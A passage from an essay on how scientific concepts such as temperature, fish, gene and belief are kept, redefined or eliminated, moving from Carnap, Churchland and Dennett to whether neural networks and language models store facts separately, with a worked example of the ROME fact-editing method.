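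On Chang's account, experimenters escaped the circularity gradually. At first they trusted an instrument because it rose when things felt hotter. Once it had proved reliable, they used it to overrule their sense of touch. Galileo's friend Giovanfrancesco Sagredo reported in 1615 that well water, which feels cold in summer and warm in winter, is warmer in summer. Experimenters then tested the instruments against each other. They often mixed equal amounts of hot and cold water and checked whether the thermometer read halfway between. Mercury did well and some other liquids did badly, but the test relied on the assumption that equal amounts of heat warm water equally at every point on the scale.

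In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a test that needed fewer assumptions: thermometers of the same type should give the same readings. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers gave the same readings even when he filled them with air at different densities. Physicists only later had a theory that relates the behaviour of an ideal gas to absolute temperature in a simple way, as Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains. On The HPS Podcast, Chang discusses the whole process, which he calls epistemic iteration, in which scientists start with something imperfect and use what they learn to correct it.

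Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, disputes the claim that thermometers corrected the sense of touch, because how warm a thing feels was never a measure of its temperature alone. After a winter night outdoors, a block of metal and a block of wood are equally cold, but the metal feels colder because of what it is made of. In Norsen's view, people formed the concept of temperature only when they used thermometers to separate it from the other causes of felt warmth. He also argues that it has been the same concept ever since, although physicists have redefined it twice, connecting it first with the energy of moving molecules and then with entropy, a measure of how many ways a system's parts can be arranged. Norsen and Chang agree that temperature was useful to scientists long before they could define it well.

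### Fish, whales and Carnap's four criteria

Carnap's best-known example of explication concerns fish. In the everyday sense he had in mind, a fish was roughly any animal that lives in water, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this with a narrower concept, which Carnap called *piscis*. It covers cold-blooded vertebrates that have gills throughout their lives.

The new concept of fish does well on Carnap's four criteria. It is similar enough to the old one, because salmon and herring still belong, and it is more exact. It is also more fruitful, which for Carnap meant that scientists can state more general laws with it. A zoologist can infer little else about an animal from the fact that it lives in water. A whale breathes air, is warm-blooded and suckles its young, so most of what is generally true of whales is also true of other mammals. Simplicity, the fourth criterion, matters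 only when concepts do equally well on the other three, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*.

Similarity and fruitfulness can conflict. A definition of fish that included whales would have been closer to ordinary usage, but zoologists would have learned less from it. Carnap held that because the old concept is inexact, nobody can prove a replacement correct, only judge how well it serves its purpose. Many zoologists now classify animals by descent, and a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon. A group that contained the common ancestor of all fish and all its descendants would therefore include cows, so many biologists no longer treat fish as a proper group. They still find the word useful for the animals that swim in rivers and seas.

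Strawson thought that explication changes the subject. In 1963 he compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. He held that if a philosophical problem comes from the way people ordinarily think, one has to examine that way of thinking, and a technical substitute does not help.

In 1818 a New York court had to decide whether whale oil counted as fish oil. State law required fish oil to be inspected for a fee, and a merchant had refused to pay the fee on whale oil. Although a leading naturalist testified that whales are not fish, the jury decided for the inspector. The naturalist was right about zoology, but his testimony didn't settle what "fish" meant in the law.

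Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, handy for a hundred jobs, but that some jobs call for a microtome, a machine that cuts very thin slices for the microscope. Scientists can adopt more exact concepts for their own work without giving up the ordinary ones. De Benedetto (2023) adds that, on Carnap's account, a concept can be exact enough for one use and not for another. Brun (2015) similarly describes explication as re-engineering concepts for theoretical purposes. On this view, the jury and the naturalist did not really disagree about whales.

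The reply works as long as people remember which sense they are using. Strawson's objection is stronger when a researcher answers a question in the new sense and readers understand the answer in the old one. If someone defined "belief" as a high score on a probe and then announced that a network has beliefs, most people would think this meant beliefs in the everyday sense.

The history of temperature suggests another answer to Strawson, that a new concept can help explain the old one. Temperature is not the same as felt warmth, but the concept let physicists explain why metal and wood at the same temperature feel different. The metal carries heat away from the hand faster. People could not have answered this question about ordinary experience by examining how they use the word "warm".

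### The gene

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909 for whatever in the reproductive cells affects an organism's inherited traits. He shortened it from "pangene", which belonged to a theory about particles of heredity, because he wanted a word free of any hypothesis. Nobody knew what genes were made of. In his Nobel lecture of 1934, the American geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan said that geneticists did not agree on whether genes were real or fictitious, and that the answer made no difference to their experiments. By then, Morgan's group had worked out the order of many genes along fruit fly chromosomes by counting how often traits were inherited together, since genes that lie close together are seldom separated.

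Geneticists once assumed that a gene was the smallest stretch of a chromosome that could do a job, the smallest that could mutate, and the smallest that could be exchanged when chromosomes swap pieces. In the 1950s the American biologist Seymour Benzer showed that these three units differ. He infected bacteria with pairs of mutant viruses that could not grow on their own. If the two viruses had defects in different working units, each supplied what the other lacked, and both multiplied. If the defects were in the same unit, the viruses could not help each other in this way, but very occasionally they exchanged pieces and produced a normal virus. The exchange must have happened inside a single working unit. Benzer proposed the words "cistron" for the unit of function, "muton" for the unit of mutation and "recon" for the unit of exchange. Biologists still use "cistron" occasionally, but they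 dropped the other two and kept the word "gene", by which they usually meant the unit of function.

That meaning became unclear as well. Biologists commonly defined a gene as a stretch of DNA that codes for one protein. In 1977 they discovered that cells often cut up the copy they make of a gene and join only some of the pieces, and that they can join them in different ways. The fruit fly gene *Dscam* has four places where the cell chooses one piece from a set, with 12, 48, 33 and 2 options. This allows 12 × 48 × 33 × 2 = 38,016 different proteins. *Dscam* therefore counts as 38,016 genes if every protein needs its own gene, but as one if a gene is a continuous stretch of DNA.

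Lenny Moss, a philosopher of biology, pointed out another conflict, between two senses of "gene". When people speak of "the gene for cystic fibrosis", they mean something that patients inherit and most other people lack. But "gene" can also mean a stretch of DNA that everyone has, damaged versions of which cause the disease. Moss argued that people who treat these two senses as one come to imagine that DNA contains a ready-made plan of the organism.

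The ambiguity of "gene" does some harm, especially outside the laboratory. Biologists have managed it more easily, because they can say "protein-coding gene" or give the exact sequence when it matters. "Gene" was also an expert's invention, like "phlogiston", so it can't show that everyday concepts tend to survive. It probably lasted because Johannsen claimed so little about what a gene was. Phlogiston chemists made a more specific claim, about which way a substance moved in a fire, that could turn out to be wrong.

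### How to tell what happened to a concept

Quine held that explication is elimination. He asked whether someone who describes pain as a state of the body has repudiated pain or given a theory of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he refused to choose and wrote that "the distinction between an eliminative and an explicative physicalism is unreal". William Lycan and George Pappas replied in 1972 that one has to choose, because either words such as "pain" name nothing, or they name states of the brain, in which case nothing has been eliminated.

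Quine's doubt is reasonable in some cases. If chemists could equally well have said that phlogiston does not exist or that it is hydrogen, their choice was mostly about words. This is much harder to believe about demons, because there is nothing comparable to identify them with. To tell such cases apart, it helps to ask whether the concept's old central claims are still true, whether its clear examples still belong together, and whether the new laws can be stated without the word.

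| Concept | Old central claims | Clear cases | Needed in new laws? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phlogiston | False: burning releases no such substance | Burning and calcination stay together | No | Dropped |
| Heat before Black | Partly true | Come apart when ice melts | Yes, together with "temperature" | Split |
| Fish | Mostly true | Salmon and herring stay, whales leave | Yes for Carnap, no in classification by descent | Redefined |
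| Gene | True: organisms inherit factors that affect their traits | Mostly stay, though definitions count them differently | Yes, often with a qualifier | Kept, with several definitions |

No single answer decides whether scientists keep a concept. Chemists dropped phlogiston even though its clear cases still belonged together, because oxygen explained what those cases had in common. Physicists needed the word "heat" more than before, even though its clear cases turned out to be of different kinds. Quine's point also applies to the first question, since people can disagree about which claims were central. Someone who thinks the main claim about phlogiston was that metals contain it will say that phlogiston doesn't exist, while someone who cares more about the gas that metals give off in acid may say that phlogiston is hydrogen.

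The question about laws leaves the least room for this kind of choice, but scientists can answer it only once they have the laws. Black could show that physics needed both "heat" and "temperature" because his measurements made no sense with only one of them. Nobody has laws of similar scope for what happens inside a neural network, so for now the case for or against a word such as "belief" rests mainly on the first two questions.

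## The argument from history, premise by premise

The best-known argument for giving up words such as "belief" is about human beings. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Churchland (1981) argues that folk psychology is a theory, that it is probably false, and that neuroscience may replace it as chemistry replaced alchemy. Propositional attitudes are mental states directed at a statement, such as believing or fearing that it will rain. Eliminativism is the view that these states do not exist.

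Churchland's conclusion is more cautious than his reputation suggests. He calls folk psychology a serious candidate for elimination and says that the facts so far support nothing stronger. It takes further steps to conclude that there are no beliefs. Stich and Ravenscroft (1993), in *What is Folk Psychology?*, find that eliminativists typically make four separate claims, and that it is often unclear which of them support the others. With the history included, the full argument runs as follows:

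1. Folk psychology is a theory, and "belief" and "desire" are its theoretical terms.
2. It leaves much unexplained, has hardly improved in 25 centuries and does not fit the neighbouring sciences.
3. Theories with such a record, especially those that come from common sense, have usually turned out to be seriously false.
4. So folk psychology is probably seriously false.
5. If a theory is seriously false, its central terms name nothing.
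6. So there are probably no beliefs or desires, and a mature science will not mention them.

### Whether folk psychology is a theory

People explain and predict one another's behaviour remarkably well, and Churchland thinks they could not do so without knowing some rough laws. One such law is that if someone wants an outcome, believes that an action will bring it about and can perform that action, she will perform it, unless she has conflicting desires or prefers another way to get the outcome.

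He points out that these laws have the same form as laws of physics. According to the gas law, a gas with pressure P, volume V and quantity μ has the temperature PV/μR, where R is a constant. For one mole of gas at 101,325 pascals in 0.0224 cubic metres, this gives 273 kelvins. The law about wanting and believing works the same way, but its variables take statements instead of numbers. If she wants the outcome "I stay dry" and believes the action "I take an umbrella" will bring it about, the law predicts that she takes an umbrella.

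On this view people infer beliefs from behaviour, much as physicists inferred molecules from the behaviour of gases. One objection is that people seem to know their own beliefs directly. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars answered it in 1956 with an invented story, which Stich and Ravenscroft retell. Our ancestors at first have words only for public objects and events. Then a genius called Jones suggests that people act intelligently, even when silent, because of inner episodes that resemble speech. He teaches the others to apply this theory to their neighbours. Later he trains them to report their own inner episodes without first checking their behaviour, by applauding when a report fits the behaviour and frowning when it does not. They would end up talking about their thoughts just as we do, yet all their reports could be false if Jones's theory were wrong. Sellars meant the story to show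 that confident reports about one's own mind do not guarantee that the theory behind them is true.

Real parents do not teach such a theory, and few could state one. Defenders of the premise reply that people often follow rules they can't put into words, as speakers do with grammar. But "folk psychology" could then mean several things, such as the commonplaces about the mind that people would agree to, or some structure in the head that lets them predict each other. Stich and Ravenscroft argue that on some readings folk psychology contains no claims, so it can't be false.

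Other philosophers hold that people predict others by simulation, imagining themselves in the other person's place and seeing what they would decide. This requires no theory of the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that eliminativism could still be true, because it needs only a concept of belief that sets certain requirements and a world in which nothing comes close to meeting them. Cherubs, for example, don't exist, even though they don't belong to any explanatory theory. This seems right, but it weakens the argument from history, because the failures of past theories are evidence about folk psychology only if folk psychology is also a theory.

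Another objection is that folk psychology describes how a rational person ought to think, so human lapses cannot refute it. Churchland answers that its laws are ordinary generalizations, and that not all of them describe behaviour we admire. For example, someone who desperately wants something and learns that she can't have it will usually be shattered, and nobody regards that as an ideal of reason.

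### The record of folk psychology

Churchland lists many things folk psychology does not explain, including sleep, mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, perceptual illusions and the ability to catch a ball on the run. He considers learning the most striking case. Folk psychology treats learning as storing and rearranging beliefs, but babies and animals learn without language, and children have to learn how to form and handle a rich set of beliefs in the first place.

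Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, reply that there is no reason to expect a theory of why people act to cover eyesight and sleep as well. Scientists have often been wrong about which facts a single theory should explain. Critics expected early theories of optics to explain facts about the eye and the mind, and this held the subject back. Chemists complained that Lavoisier's theory did not explain why metals shine, which earlier theories had tried to explain. Horgan and Woodward add that psychologists have used concepts much like belief and desire to build detailed theories of perception, memory and learning. Their reply works well for sleep and for catching balls but less well for learning, since a theory about beliefs ought to help explain how a creature comes to have them.

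The charge of stagnation is that we explain behaviour hardly better than Sophocles did. Horgan and Woodward doubt this. They suggest that Europeans now explain behaviour less by fixed character and more by circumstances than they did in Jane Austen's time, and are more willing to mention unconscious motives. They also compare the ordinary user of folk psychology to a detective, who applies general knowledge to particular cases rather than trying to discover new laws. People have judged for thousands of years that a rock broke a pot or that a camel died of thirst, and the lack of progress in such judgements does not make them false.

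According to Churchland, folk psychology has also narrowed in scope. People once literally believed that the wind could be angry and the moon jealous, but now they use such explanations only for humans and the higher animals. He counts this as decline, but it could equally be progress, because people learned where these explanations work. Either way, this history is a reason to be cautious about extending them again.

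His third complaint is the most important. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory and neuroscience support each other, and he sees no sign that neuroscientists will find anything that matches belief and desire. Horgan and Woodward agree that a neat match is unlikely, but deny that folk psychology needs one. They adopt the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that every particular mental event is a brain event, although no law connects kinds of mental event with kinds of brain event. Similarly, every payment is some physical event, and people accept that payments are real even though coins, cheques and bank transfers have no physical property in common that makes them payments.

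Churchland tries to block this kind of defence with a story about alchemy. Alchemists believed that a spirit called mercury gave metals their shine and made them melt. Suppose one of the last alchemists, faced with modern chemistry, said that "ensouled by mercury" just means whatever state makes a thing shine, melt when heated and combine with similar things. Chemists could not refute him, because he would no longer be saying anything about what metals contain. Churchland concludes that redefining its terms this way could save any theory, however bad.

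A theory can be true without matching the categories of a more basic science, as Horgan and Woodward say, but this alone is no reason to believe the theory. Jackson and Pettit (*In defence of folk psychology*, 1990) think a reason to believe folk psychology is easy to find. As they understand it, folk psychology describes only what mental states do, so we can check that people fit the description and the Taj Mahal does not.

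### Whether the historical sample is fair

Besides alchemy, Churchland mentions Aristotle's cosmology and the idea that living things contain a vital force. Like phlogiston and caloric, these were largely the doctrines of experts. His examples from common sense are that all things fall in one preferred direction in space, that weight belongs to a body by itself, that a moving object soon stops unless something pushes it, and that the heavens turn once a day. All of these are false, but he does not count the common-sense ideas that survived. The concepts of light, heat and fish all did in some form, and so did the judgements about pots and camels.

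The sample might be biased. Churchland himself says that people admit common sense contains a theory only when the theory is ancient and obviously false. If so, a list of folk theories will contain too many failures. Suppose common sense had produced 20 theories, 10 of them false, and historians noticed all 10 false ones but only 2 of the true ones. The list would then have a failure rate of 10 in 12, or 83 per cent, although the real rate was 50 per cent.

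*Folklore Mind* (2015) points out that folk astronomy lost its standing mostly because scientific astronomy clearly worked much better. Scientists did not have to wait for everyone to agree. In a poll the paper cites, only 34 per cent of Britons knew that the Earth goes round the Sun and takes a year to do it. Neuroscience has not yet produced a comparable rival to folk psychology for predicting what people will do next. Churchland himself called folk psychology unsurpassed at this in a 1979 book, which Dennett quotes.

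The philosopher Jerry Fodor, a vigorous defender of the existence of beliefs, inferred from this success that folk psychology is roughly true. Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), published a month after Churchland's paper, attacked such inferences. It lists theories that succeeded in their day although, as far as we now know, their central terms referred to nothing. The list includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, phlogiston, caloric, and the ether, a medium that physicists thought light waves needed.

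Laudan's list weakens Fodor's inference, but his argument also works against Churchland. Lu notes in *Handout of Laudan's "A Confutation of Convergent Realism"* that Laudan also gave examples of theories that named real things but had little success, such as early atomic theories in chemistry. If a theory can name real things and still explain little, then the many gaps in folk psychology do not show that there are no beliefs.

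Others reply to Laudan that scientists often kept the structure of the theories on his list. In the 1820s the French physicist Augustin Fresnel, who believed in the ether, derived a formula for how much light glass reflects. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism leads to the same formula, and physicists still use it, though they have dropped the ether. Similarly, they kept Carnot's limit on the efficiency of engines after they dropped caloric.

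In folk psychology, the corresponding structure would be the pattern that connects wanting, believing and acting. Neuroscientists might find that this pattern holds even though the states that produce it are nothing like beliefs as people imagine them. By the standards of the structural reply, folk psychology would then have been partly right. The historical argument is therefore less decisive than it looks, because a theory can lose its central objects and keep much of what made it useful.

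### From a false theory to an empty word

Even if folk psychology is seriously false, the conclusion that beliefs do not exist depends on how words refer to things. On a description-based account, a theoretical term refers to whatever fits most of the theory's description. If nothing comes close, the term refers to nothing. On this account, "phlogiston" referred to nothing because no substance leaves both burning wood and rusting iron.

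On a causal account, people attach a word to something they have encountered, and the word still names that thing even if most of what they say about it is wrong. Ancient astronomers took the stars to be lights fixed to a turning sphere. Hardly anything fits that description, yet we say that the ancients were mistaken about the stars, not that there are no stars. So the fifth premise, that the central terms of a seriously false theory name nothing, is wrong as a general rule.

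The causal account has the opposite fault, because under it too few terms fail to refer. If chemists introduced "phlogiston" as a name for whatever is responsible for burning, the word might turn out to name oxygen. "Demon" might likewise name the causes of epilepsy, and few people would accept either result.

The American philosopher Stephen Stich later raised this difficulty against his own earlier position. In 1983 he had argued that cognitive science would probably have no place for beliefs. In the 1990s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to think that nobody could say in a principled way how wrong a theory must be before its terms refer to nothing. People's intuitions about imaginary cases conflict, and so do the accounts of reference built on them. Without such a standard, the question whether science will eliminate beliefs has no clear answer.

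The Encyclopedia objects that this would trouble those who believe in beliefs as much as those who don't. It also notes that most of us are sure "demon" and "black bile" name nothing, even without an agreed account of reference. That is true, but it settles only the clear cases. "Belief" looks more like "phlogiston" as used by a chemist who had identified it with hydrogen. Something real lies behind much of the talk, but it is unclear how much of the old description it has to fit for the word to name it. Stich's doubt seems most reasonable about such cases.

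### The charge of self-refutation

Many critics have said that eliminativists refute themselves. To assert something sincerely, one has to believe it. So anyone who sincerely asserts that there are no beliefs has at least one belief, and the assertion is false.

Churchland replies with an analogy he takes from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, when people thought that a vital spirit distinguished living things from dead ones, someone might have argued that if a doubter were right, he would have no vital spirit himself, so he would be dead and his words would be meaningless noise. The vitalist's argument fails because it assumes the theory that the doubter rejects. In the same way, the critic of eliminativism assumes folk psychology's claim that assertion requires belief.

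The reply succeeds against the simple version, but the eliminativist still needs another account of what people do when they assert something, and Churchland's paper only hints at one. The philosopher Paul Boghossian offers a harder version, which concerns meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some eliminativists deny that mental states have content, or in other words that they are about anything. Boghossian argues that their reasons would apply equally to sentences. But a sentence that is not about anything cannot be true or false, so the eliminativist could no longer call folk psychology false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey answer that eliminativists could adopt a different account of meaning. They think the difficulty of finding one makes eliminativism implausible rather than incoherent.

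### Fodor's sentences and Dennett's patterns

Fodor thought that the brain stores beliefs in a "language of thought". On his view, someone who believes that the president dislikes terrorists has a structure in the brain whose parts stand for the president, disliking and terrorists. The same parts in another order would make up the belief that terrorists dislike the president. These structures cause behaviour through their form, as symbols do in a computer. Fodor also said that the collapse of folk psychology would be the greatest intellectual catastrophe in human history. Historians, for example, could no longer ask whether Lincoln freed the slaves because he wanted to end slavery or because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy.

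Churchland finds it implausible that the brain contains sentence-like structures, because humans learn language late, with brains that evolved for many other tasks. Neuroscientists have not found anything in the brain that looks like sentences. Defenders of Fodor answer that examining a computer's wiring would not reveal the symbols in its program either. But Churchland and Fodor both think the truth of folk psychology depends on whether the brain has the right kind of structure.

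In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) denies that it depends on this. He uses "intentional stance" for the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The strategy works, so behaviour must have some order that makes these predictions possible. Dennett asks what makes such an order real.

He had a program print images of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row had ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which produced five black bars. The program then flipped some of the dots at random, from 1 per cent in the clearest image to 50 per cent in the worst. One can always send such an image to someone else by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. But one can also send the rule for the bars and a list of the exceptions. If each dot flips with probability p, the shortest possible list takes on average 900 × (−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1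 − p)) bits:

| Dots flipped | Average number of exceptions | Bits to list the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 |
| 33% | 297 | 823 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 |

Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full listing, whether or not anyone has found that description. At 33 per cent noise, the bars still allow a shorter description if the rule for them takes fewer than 77 bits to state. At 50 per cent they don't, although the same program made the image. Compression software also compresses noisier images less. Geometry Matters reproduces a test in which six 65-kilobyte checkerboard images, each noisier than the last, came out at 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes.

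Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours that are on stays as it is, a cell with three comes on, and every other cell goes off. Some groups of five cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid, and an observer who recognizes one can predict where it will be without calculating every cell. In principle, one could use gliders to build a chess-playing computer from about ten trillion cells. Someone who knew only the rule could predict the computer perfectly with an enormous amount of calculation, but treating it as a chess player would often let them guess its next move in a moment, though they would sometimes be wrong.

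Dennett thinks beliefs are real in this sense. We expect a person who sees a brick coming to duck, and nobody could work this out by tracing every photon and neuron. A better neuroscience would make fewer mistakes, but he doubts it would be simple enough for people to prefer it. He also accepts that two observers might find different patterns of belief in the same person. They could predict her behaviour equally well overall and still disagree about whether she will take her own life, and there would be no deeper fact about which of them had described her real beliefs.

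Horgan and Woodward objected to Dennett's earlier work on the grounds that beliefs cause actions, whereas a useful fiction cannot cause anything. In *Real Patterns* Dennett answers that a predictive pattern is enough for causation. For example, a sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. What people come to believe when they see the sign predicts this difference better than the colour of the lettering does.

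A more serious difficulty is that the criterion is easy to meet. Phlogiston chemists had one short rule that covered burning, calcination and the recovery of metals with charcoal, and the pattern it described was real even though phlogiston did not exist. A prediction made with the word "belief" can likewise succeed because of a real pattern, even if people are wrong about what produces it. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) raises another problem, which is that data scientists' actual practice does not fit neatly with Dennett's idea of a high-level model as compressed data. Expecting someone to duck, for instance, does not give us a short code from which we could recover the state of her neurons.

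### What carries over to artificial networks

Some of the argument does not apply to artificial networks. Both the supposed 25 centuries of stagnation and the successes concern explanations of people and animals, so neither researchers who use the word "belief" for a network nor their critics can cite that record as support. The charge of self-refutation also fails, since a person can believe that networks have no beliefs. Concluding that they have none would not be the sort of catastrophe Fodor feared, because historians could go on explaining Lincoln's decisions as before.

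People also resist eliminativism because they seem to find beliefs in themselves when they reflect. There is no comparable first-person testimony from a network that a theory would have to fit. Language models do produce sentences that begin "I believe", but they learned to do so from human text, so these sentences alone are poor evidence of an inner state.

The problem of reference takes a different form for networks. On the causal account, "belief" might name a real human state even if folk psychology is badly wrong about it, because people attached the word to that state. Since they did not attach it to anything in a network, it would apply there only if the network has the same kind of state, which is hard to judge before anyone knows what kind of state it is in humans. The description-based account is easier to use because a researcher can say which requirements a state must meet to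 count as a belief and test for them, although another researcher may choose different ones.

These tests can be much more direct in a network than in a brain, because researchers can read and change every number in the network. The model that Poulis and colleagues studied computes 131,072 activations across its layers for each piece of text, or about 13 million for a passage of 100 pieces. A list of these activations corresponds to Dennett's full listing of dots, and nobody has such a list for a human brain. Researchers can therefore ask how much a description in terms of beliefs leaves out, and whether it predicts the output better than an equally short description that doesn't mention beliefs.

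Having complete access to the numbers does not mean that anyone understands them. Churchland imagined a future science in which a mental state is a shape in a space of four or five dimensions and a spoken sentence is only a one-dimensional projection of it. A probe's score is a projection of this sort. On the toy direction (0, −2, 3), for example, the activations (4, 1, 3) and (2, 4, 5) both score 7, so the score does not show how they differ. But researchers can change the activations without changing the score and see whether the output changes. If it does, the score leaves out something that matters.

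Fodor's requirement that beliefs be separate structures that cause behaviour can also be tested. Researchers can look for the structure that stores one fact, alter it and see whether other stored facts change too. In 1990 William Ramsey, Stich and Joseph Garon argued that some networks contain no such structures, and that human memory contains none either if it works the same way.

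## Whether a network stores its beliefs one by one

*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) argues that people think of beliefs as separate items, an idea it calls propositional modularity. In its example, Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but he has forgotten nothing else. Propositional modularity combines three claims: beliefs are separate states that a person can gain or lose one at a time, each has a content, and each can act alone in producing behaviour or further beliefs.

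A story about Inspector Clouseau illustrates the last claim. A butler tells Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief would be enough to infer that the butler is lying. In folk psychology, there is a fact about which belief Clouseau used, and the other may have played no part, even if he had held it for years.

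Ramsey and colleagues argued that a network which spreads all its information over all its weights contains nothing that fits this description. They concluded that if human memory is such a network, there are no beliefs, but they thought it was too early to tell whether it is. Their argument also requires the network to be a model of memory itself, not just of the brain tissue underneath it.

### Networks A and B

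To illustrate the point, they trained a small network, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each unit computes a single activation, and the hidden units lie between the input and the output. The network had to classify 16 propositions, ten of them true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false, such as "Fish have fleas". They encoded each proposition as a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

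If every unit is connected to every unit in the next layer, the network has 16 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 68 weights. Each hidden or output unit also has a bias, a number added to its total, which makes 73 numbers in all. No group of these numbers is reserved for "Dogs have fur". Many of them contribute to every answer, and each helps to encode many propositions. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

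Network B learned the same 16 propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". Older models of memory gave each proposition its own node in a diagram, so learning another would have meant adding a node and a few links. Here the differences between the two networks were "many and widespread", and Ramsey and colleagues could not identify any of them as the new proposition. But two networks trained on the same 16 propositions from different random starting weights would usually differ throughout too, so the differences do not show how much the extra proposition changed.

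Networks A and B both encode that dogs have fur, and one could train any number of others to do so, but Ramsey and colleagues saw no feature of the weights and units that all these networks share. If so, the people who believe that dogs have fur would not form a group about which a science of networks could state laws. They compared beliefs to caloric, though they admitted that the verdict in such cases is a "judgment call".

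### Activation patterns and Egan's reply

Several philosophers answered that the separate states do exist, in the network's activations. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Each proposition produces a different set of four values, and so has its own point in a four-dimensional space. Ramsey and colleagues replied that these patterns do not last. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when they were not thinking about it, whereas a network has only one activation pattern at a time.

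Critics then proposed that a lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern, just as a sugar cube is soluble even when it is dry. Dispositions last, but in Network A the same weights underlie all of them. Ramsey and colleagues therefore could make no sense of the idea that the disposition for the hotel belief was at work on one occasion and the disposition for the train belief on another.

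Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that folk psychology is committed to something like propositional modularity. Her one qualification is that people rarely gain or lose a belief entirely on its own, since someone who forgets that he unplugged the phone also forgets that he unplugged something. She mainly objects that, even if no separate part of the network represents a proposition, it does not follow that the representation causes nothing, because a state spread over many units can still be a cause.

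She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists say that the gene causes the disease, and this would remain true even if biochemists had no laws about the gene's complicated chemical structure. Similarly, a belief could have a distinct role in psychology even if the state that realizes it looked arbitrary to someone studying the network.

Egan also doubts that ordinary people have any view about how the mind stores beliefs. Children can explain behaviour by beliefs and desires at about age six, and there is no evidence that they think a cause inside the head must be a separate structure. On her view, folk psychology requires only internal states that have content and produce behaviour. Folk psychology would be false of a robot if Martian scientists controlled its every movement from outside, but few discoveries about the brain would refute it. She also does not think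 that one account has to cover all beliefs. A belief in use may be a pattern of activation, while a long-held one depends on the weights and the history of learning.

This answers the claim that distributed storage alone rules out beliefs. It doesn't show that any particular network has them, because on Egan's account a belief still needs a causal role of its own. A word processor may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, yet someone who knew the addresses could erase that sentence and leave the others intact. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding a hidden code of this kind in a network would seriously undermine their argument, which makes the question testable. But they thought it was up to their critics to show that such a code was likely.

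### How a language model recalls a fact

Experiments have since looked for something like this in language models. Most of these models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and compute a list of activations for each token at every layer. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. The layer adds both results to the activations it received, so information accumulates from one layer to the next.

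A feed-forward module consists mainly of two grids of weights, or matrices. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed reading it as a memory with keys and values. Each neuron in the first half responds to a pattern in the text, called its key. For example, they found a neuron that responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in the letter "a". When a neuron is active, the second half of the module adds the corresponding value, which makes certain next words more likely.

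In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method they called causal tracing to look for where GPT models recall facts. They gave a model the words "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every activation. They then ran it again with random noise added to the input for "Space Needle", so that it was likely to miss the right answer, "Seattle". In a third run, they kept the noise but restored the original activations at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those activations carry information the answer depends on.

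Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. The noise reduced the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations of layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name raised it by 8.7 points. Restoring only what a feed-forward module had added at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the information to the end of the sentence.

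### Rewriting a single fact

If this is right, changing the weights of one such module should change one fact. Meng and colleagues treated the module's second matrix, W, as a memory that turns a key k into a value Wk. To store a new value v\* under the key k\*, they replaced W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The term v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the new value and the current one. C summarizes the other keys in the memory, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. The formula makes the memory return exactly v\* for k\* and changes the values of other keys as little as possible. The change is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix, hence the method's name, Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME.

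Suppose that we want to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome in a toy memory and leave Big Ben in London. The key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 1) and the key for Big Ben is (1, 0). The values are (3, 1) for Paris, (1, 1) for London and (1, 4) for Rome. A matrix W with the rows (1, 2) and (1, 0) stores both facts, since it turns (1, 1) into (3, 1) and (1, 0) into (1, 1). The edit then goes as follows:

- C is the sum of each key multiplied by itself as a column times a row, which gives the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1).
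- C⁻¹k\* is (0, 1), and multiplying this by the key (1, 1) gives 1.
- Λ is therefore Rome minus Paris, or (−2, 3).
- Adding Λ to the second column of W gives the rows (1, 0) and (1, 3).

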